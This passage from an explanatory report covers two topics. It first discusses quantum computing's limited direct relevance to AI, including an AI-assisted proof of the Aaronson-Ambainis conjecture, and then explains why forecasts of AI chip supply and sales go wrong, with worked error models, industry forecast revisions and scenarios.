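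According to the newsletter gttp, the work is a real contribution to theory but still has to beat the specialised methods that practitioners use and run on actual hardware. Zhao and colleagues compared it only with general-purpose algorithms, so the saving on real data could be smaller than their simulations suggest. Other theorists are already building on the idea. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses the same gradual rotations in a setting where requests for answers arrive in the middle of the data.

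### Speedups without special structure

Shor's factoring algorithm is exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers because it exploits a hidden repeating pattern in the problem. Quantum computers would be useful for far more tasks if they could get similar speedups on data without such a pattern. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2014) proposed a conjecture that, if true, rules out such speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

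The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture in November 2026 with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the result by counting "looks", the times a computer reads its input. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many bits in superposition.

After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with no term that multiplies more than 2T bits together. Suppose, to take PSI's example, that the probability is

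0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is 0 or 1. The fourth bit has by far the most influence. Before an ordinary computer reads any bits, the probability could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. If it reads the fourth bit and finds a 1, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.9.

The theorem guarantees that such a polynomial has a fairly influential bit unless the polynomial's value barely varies. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential bit until it can predict the quantum computer's answer. On all but a small fraction of inputs, the number of looks it needs grows at most as a fixed power of T. A quantum computer can still need fewer looks on random data, but not exponentially fewer.

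In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the theorem rules out only a type of speedup that most experts already doubted. He was replying to readers who took it to mean that quantum computers would never be useful. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or simulations of physics and chemistry. It also doesn't cover search problems, for which researchers found an exponential speedup on random data in 2022.

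The theorem is only indirect evidence about AI, because text and images are far from random and could contain patterns that a quantum computer could exploit. But nobody has found one that helps with language modelling, and the theorem shows that superposition alone won't provide an exponential saving. The theorem is compatible with the result of Zhao and colleagues because it limits how often a computer has to read its input, not how much memory it needs.

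### Indirect benefits

Quantum computers might help AI without doing any of an AI chip's work, most plausibly by simulating molecules and materials, which themselves obey quantum mechanics. Zhao and colleagues count this among the few tasks with a well-established quantum advantage. Such simulations also avoid the data problem, because the input can be a short description of a molecule and the output a single number, such as its energy.

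Better simulations could help chipmakers find new insulators, wiring metals or light-sensitive coatings. They would be most useful for materials whose electrons interact so strongly that ordinary approximations fail. But chemists would still have to make each candidate material, and engineers would have to fit it into a process with hundreds of steps without lowering the yield. Chipmakers are cautious even with equipment that already works. TSMC, for example, plans to wait until 2030 to adopt the High-NA lithography machines that Intel already uses. If quantum computers began producing useful materials simulations around 2030, the first effects on chip supply would probably come in the second half of the 2030s. The simulations would do little to ease the current shortages of HBM and lithography machines.

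Quantum computers could also run simulations that produce training data for AI models in chemistry and materials science. An ordinary neural network would learn from the simulations and then make fast predictions about similar molecules. The main limit is the number of simulations a quantum computer can run. If each took an hour, one machine would produce fewer than 9,000 results a year. Researchers could make do with fewer quantum results by first training the model on many approximate calculations that need little compute, then using the quantum results to correct its errors.

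A quantum computer could also be connected directly to an experiment. Google's *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* describes a 2022 demonstration on the company's Sycamore processor, in which a quantum learner worked directly on quantum data instead of on ordinary measurements. For many tasks it could learn exponentially faster than any ordinary method, and the advantage remained despite the processor's errors. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the advantage would extend to language or images, so its use may be limited to physics and chemistry.

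These science models would still train and run on ordinary AI chips, so success here would add to the demand for chips.

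## Why forecasts of chip supply go wrong

In December 2025, the chip industry's statistics organisation expected worldwide chip sales of $975 billion in 2026. A year later it expected $1.8 trillion. Forecasts several years ahead are even less reliable, because small errors in a growth rate compound and chipmakers often can't tell how many of their orders reflect real demand. The limits on supply over the next two years are easier to predict, since building a factory takes at least that long.

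### How small errors compound

Small differences in the estimated growth rate compound into large differences in forecasts of chip supply. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each year grows 3.3-fold annually, which would mean about 119-fold growth in four years. Its October estimate of 2.5-fold would mean about 39-fold growth, a third as much, though the annual rates differ by a factor of only 1.32. The 90% confidence interval around the January estimate, 2.7 to 4.1, gives anything from 53-fold to 283-fold growth.

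An error in the starting level stays constant in percentage terms. An analyst who overestimates today's sales by 20% but gets the growth rate right will be 20% too high in every later year.

### A model of forecast errors

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far forecasts of this kind usually miss. They took the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and repeatedly forecast each one using only the data available at some earlier date. Their model is a random walk with drift:

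log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level and does not return to the old trend line. To make a forecast, they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average t years ahead. If the shocks are independent of one another, the error in the logarithm has

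variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

where s, the volatility, is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term covers the t shocks that are still to come. The second covers the error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of s²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake t times, which multiplies the variance by t².

Suppose AI chip sales follow this model, and a forecaster has estimated growth of 2.5-fold a year from four years of data. If volatility is 0.24, as it was for transistor costs, the variance for a four-year forecast is 0.24² × (4 + 16/4) = 0.46, and the standard deviation is 0.68. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, so its ends are the central forecast divided and multiplied by about 3.1. The central forecast is 39-fold growth, with a range of 13-fold to 119-fold. The January growth rate gives 119-fold growth, which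 is at the top of the range.

Farmer and Lafond studied costs, and sales may well be more volatile. The range is very sensitive to this.

| Volatility | Where it comes from | 90% range for growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Transistor costs | 13-fold to 119-fold |
| 0.38 | DRAM costs | 7-fold to 229-fold |
| About 0.5 | AI chip sales that grew 6-fold, 2.5-fold and 2.5-fold in successive years | 4-fold to 400-fold |

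The last row is based on only three growth rates, so its volatility estimate could be far off. Shocks also tend to be followed by shocks in the same direction (autocorrelation). Transistor costs showed slight autocorrelation, enough to raise the top of the first range from 119 to about 135.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes the drift never changes. Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year for two years, and then a shortage of EUV machines, of which four years of earlier data showed no sign, cuts growth to 1.5-fold a year. After four years sales have grown 14-fold, which is just inside the first range. After six years they have grown 32-fold, which is below the formula's range of 53 to 1,126.

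Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks explicitly, but their tests include the ones that happened, and they found that breaks were too small and rare to make forecasting useless. That finding is less reassuring for AI chips than for technologies in general, because there is a specific reason to expect a break around the end of the decade. Breaks can also speed progress up, as when better methods cut the estimated number of qubits needed to crack RSA encryption from 20 million to under 1 million.

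Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that its forecasts are only slightly better than those based on time. The two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

### Forecasts of chip sales

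WSTS, a non-profit organisation of chip companies, collects the industry's sales figures and publishes a forecast twice a year. In August 2025 it forecast sales of $800 billion for 2026 (WSTS, 2025). Its December report, *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), raised this to $975 billion, and its report the following June, *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), raised it to more than $1.5 trillion. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026), gives the newest WSTS forecast for 2026 as $1.8 trillion.

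| Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | Memory | Logic | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 295 | 391 | 975 |
| June 2026 | 804 | 411 | 1,511 |
| December 2026 | 1,020 | 465 | 1,803 |
| Change over the year | +725 | +74 | +828 |

WSTS underestimated logic sales by about a sixth and memory sales by more than two-thirds, and memory accounts for 88% of the forecast's error. Memory factories could not have expanded that much in a year, so higher prices must explain most of the difference. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong about sales in dollars but much closer on the number of chips.

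Other forecasts were also too low. In April, Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast chip sales of just over $1.3 trillion, allowing for a 125% rise in DRAM prices. It raised the forecast to $1.6 trillion in August. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* expected sales to pass $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but they passed it in 2026.

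The same organisation had done much better two years earlier. In spring 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast sales of $611 billion for that year, and the result was $631 billion. It expected memory sales to grow by 77%, and they grew by 79%. Part of the year had already passed, but the same was true of the June 2026 forecast, which was still about $290 billion below the latest one. Some large swings can be predicted. The 2024 rebound followed a slump that everyone in the industry had seen, but the 2026 boom had no close precedent.

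### TSMC's guidance

TSMC has also been too cautious, but much less so. The figures in the table come from TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025), TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the news site t.media (2026), TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

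| Date of guidance | Revenue growth in 2026 | Capital spending in 2026 | Yearly growth in AI accelerator revenue, 2024 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | None given | None given | Mid-40s % |
| January 2026 | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion | Mid-to-high 50s % |
| April 2026 | Above 30% | Near the top of that range | See below |
| July 2026 | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion | Higher, but no figure |
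| October 2026 | About 44% | $60–64 billion | No new figure |

If growth does reach 44%, TSMC's revenue in 2026 will be about 11% higher than the company expected in January. TSMC is better placed to forecast than WSTS because its customers discuss their plans with it two to three years ahead, its output depends on factories it already has, and it avoids sudden price rises. It also has a reason to forecast low, since investors punish companies that miss their targets. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $46.7 billion, above its forecast of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion.

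The long-term forecast changed much more. Growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 in five years, and growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5, so in three months TSMC had raised the revenue it implicitly expected from AI accelerators in 2029 by about half. When an analyst asked for an update in July, chief executive C. C. Wei declined to give a number because the number kept rising.

### The AI 2027 forecast

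The compute forecast behind AI 2027, published in 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates imply a stock of about 7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. At the projected rate, it would have reached about 16 million a year later, but Epoch AI estimates that it reached 20 million. In the year to mid-2026 the stock grew about 2.6-fold, again faster than projected.

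The forecast was therefore too low for its first year and a half, but not by much. The gap of a quarter is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of the stock, so the growth rates are better evidence that the forecast was too low.

A forecast of chip supply may leave out Chinese production. This would barely affect the world total, since Huawei will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. It would matter far more in a forecast of how China compares with the United States, which is central to AI 2027's scenario.

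### From a slump to a shortage

An earlier glut helped cause the memory shortage of 2026. During the pandemic people bought more phones and computers than usual, and memory makers expanded. When demand fell in 2022, customers used up their stockpiles before buying more, and prices collapsed. WSTS's figures imply memory sales of about $92 billion in 2023, less than a tenth of what WSTS expects for 2026. Memory makers lost money, cut production and postponed investment. Factories postponed in 2023 were not there in 2025 and 2026, when AI developers needed their output.

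A moderate shortage can raise prices several-fold. Suppose that, at the old price, buyers want 30% more memory than factories can make, and that a 1% price increase cuts purchases by only about 0.2% (a price elasticity of 0.2). The price then has to rise by a factor of 1.3^(1/0.2) = 1.3^5, or about 3.7, before demand matches supply. If factories also produce 20% more than the year before, sales in dollars rise by a factor of 1.2 × 3.7, or about 4.5.

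WSTS expects memory sales in 2026 to be 4.4 times as high as in 2025. This is close to the increase in the example, but the example's numbers are invented, so the match isn't evidence of the true size of the shortage. The example only illustrates how a forecaster could misjudge demand by 30% and miss sales by a factor of almost four.

High prices then encourage memory makers to build factories that open years later. If those factories made 30% more memory than buyers wanted at the high price, the same calculation implies that the price would fall by almost three-quarters.

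Chipmakers are slow to expand because they have lived through this before. Ben Bajarin, the analyst who expected $1 trillion by the end of the decade, told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers fear being left with capacity they can't use seven or eight years from now. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). At 7% a year, capacity takes about ten years to double.

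### Orders that exaggerate demand

Orders are a distorted measure of demand because companies also order to build up stock. The distortion grows at each step up the supply chain, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a cloud company uses 100 units of memory a month and keeps two months' supply in stock. It buys from a server maker, which also keeps two months' supply and buys from a memory maker. Then the cloud company's use rises by 20% and stays there.

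| Month | Memory used | Cloud company's orders | Server maker's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the first month the cloud company orders 120 units to use and another 40 to raise its stock from 200 to 240. The server maker expects orders to stay at 160, so it wants a stock of 320 and orders 280. A month later it has too much stock and orders only 40. The memory maker's orders almost triple and then collapse, although the final customer's use changed only once. If the memory maker had built a factory to supply 280 units a month, it would have more than twice the capacity it needed.

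Real companies don't react this mechanically, but shortages give them another reason to exaggerate their orders. Buyers that expect to get only part of an order ask for more than they need, as some of SK Hynix's customers may be doing. They may also place the same order with three suppliers and later cancel two. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that chip managers have "precisely zero" real visibility of demand.

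That is too strong for TSMC, which predicted its 2026 revenue to within about 10%. But Wei described the same problem in July. He said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Each customer may sincerely expect to win a large share of the AI market, but they can't all be right.

TSMC therefore checks its customers' claims against other evidence. 박 reports that it looks at cloud companies' spending and finances, the progress of their data centres and the supply of power, and has sent a team to the United States as part of these checks. It still expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. The checks make TSMC less likely to be fooled by double orders, but it can't tell from them whether customers will earn enough from AI to keep buying.

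### Missing data and moving limits

Forecasters often don't know how much capacity exists today. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce projected that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity would reach about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is about 66,000, and nobody outside TSMC can tell which figure is closer.

News reports also introduce errors. In April 2026, t.media reported that TSMC had just raised its AI growth forecast from 45% to between 54% and 56% a year. TSMC had already raised it to the mid-to-high fifties in January. A forecaster who relied on both dates could count the same increase twice.

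Even with perfect data, a forecast can go wrong if it models the wrong limit. A forecast that tracked only packaging capacity in 2025 would have missed the memory shortage. Chip companies also find it difficult to identify the right limit. In July 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance. By October, TSMC was describing equipment supply as tight.

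Forecast errors are larger when a few buyers make most of the decisions. If 500 buyers of equal size each misjudge their needs by 30%, independently, most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by about 30% ÷ √500, or 1.3%. With five buyers, it is off by about 13%. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and their errors aren't independent, because they follow the same news and compete for the same customers. Governments can also change the market suddenly, as the United States did when it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Random-walk models describe such events poorly because their shocks are too smooth.

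### What forecasters can predict

Still, physical lead times are long and fairly stable. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high volume. Its customers can't speed this up much by paying more.

TSMC has also kept to some of its recent dates. In January 2026 it expected its second Arizona factory to start volume production in the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed this to the third quarter. But an announced investment is much weaker evidence of future supply than a factory building. When TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July, Wei said it had no firm schedule because the timing would depend on the market and customers.

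Gains from finer manufacturing are predictable as well, partly because they are small. Chips made with TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, should run 10 to 15% faster than chips made with its 2nm process at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. A14 should also fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area, a gain of about 7 or 8% a year over the two to three years between the processes. Changes in chip design and in the links between chips can bring much larger gains, which are harder to predict.

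Clean room space is a better guide to the maximum supply of chips than to actual output, because a chipmaker can leave a clean room empty if orders fall but can't use one that hasn't been built. Forecasts of capacity one or two years ahead are therefore more reliable than forecasts of demand, and forecasts of memory prices are the least reliable.

### Ranges and physical limits

A useful forecast gives a range and the probability that the result will fall inside it. The forecaster can then check how often results fell inside the ranges. If only six in ten results fall inside their 90% ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

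Physical limits can narrow a statistical range. The industry sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, so the random-walk model's first range, 13-fold to 119-fold growth, gives sales of about 170 million to 1.5 billion H100e in 2029. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, 1.5 billion would need about 440 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. On the more generous estimate, the world's EUV machines could support only about 330 gigawatts even in 2030, and only if they made nothing but AI chips. If half of the machines' time went to AI chips, the limit would be around 580 million H100e. The central forecast of about 510 million is only just below that limit, so actual sales are more likely to fall short of the trend than to exceed it by much, though the EUV estimate is uncertain.

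### Scenarios

Scenarios are better than a single range when the trend might break. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible scenarios for AI capabilities up to 2030, in which progress slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. It also gives possible causes for a slowdown, such as a shortage of energy, and for an acceleration, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

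The same method works for chips. The scenarios below assume sales of about 33 million H100e in 2026, and the growth rates are illustrative.

| Scenario | Growth from 2027 to 2029 | Sales in 2029 (H100e) | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 2.5-fold a year | 510 million | Memory makers, TSMC and ASML expand on schedule |
| Memory and EUV machines stay scarce | 1.7-fold a year | 160 million | Designers put less HBM in each chip; ASML's deliveries slip |
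| Chip designs improve unusually fast | 3-fold a year | 880 million | New chips deliver far more compute per wafer than planned |
| Investors pull back | Sales halve in 2027, then grow 1.5-fold a year | 37 million | Buyers cancel orders; delivery times shorten |

The highest result is 24 times the lowest. The two low scenarios have opposite causes. In one, buyers want more chips than factories can make, while in the other, factories stand partly idle. An average of the four results would hide this difference, and a policy or business plan that suits one low scenario could be a mistake in the other.

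### Leading indicators

Leading indicators help a forecaster work out early which scenario is happening. Spending on factories and machines changes first, and chip sales follow.

| Indicator | Recent figure | How far ahead it points | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's capital spending | $40.9 billion in 2025; $60–64 billion planned for 2026 | Two to three years | New processes cost more per wafer |
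| Sales of wafer-making equipment | $143.9 billion forecast for 2026, up 23% | One to two years | Covers all kinds of chips |
| EUV machine production | About 65 planned for 2026 | One to two years | Memory and logic makers share the machines |
| HBM orders and prices | SK Hynix's customers ask for twice what it can supply | Several months | Double ordering |

The equipment figure comes from the industry association SEMI (2026), which raised it significantly from its forecast at the end of 2025. TSMC's spending is growing about twice as fast, but its capacity will grow more slowly than its spending. TSMC says that 2nm capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3nm capacity, and that A14 will cost more still.

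Analysts already disagree about TSMC's capital spending in 2027. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%，全年增速上调至44%，考虑在美进一步扩产*, reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Even $75 billion would be a fifth more than the midpoint of the 2026 plan, so the forecasts suggest more capacity around the end of the decade but are little help in predicting capacity in 2027.

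Machines delivered to a factory are stronger evidence of future chip supply than orders, because customers can cancel orders. Cancellations and shorter delivery times are useful signs of a downturn because they appear before sales fall.

Forecasters also need to update quickly. In August 2026, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) replaced its second-quarter forecast with the actual result and left its later growth assumptions unchanged. That change alone raised the 2026 total from $1.51 trillion to about $1.66 trillion, halfway to the December figure. WSTS has raised its 2026 forecast four times in a row. When revisions keep going the same way, the forecaster is reacting too slowly and should make the next one larger.
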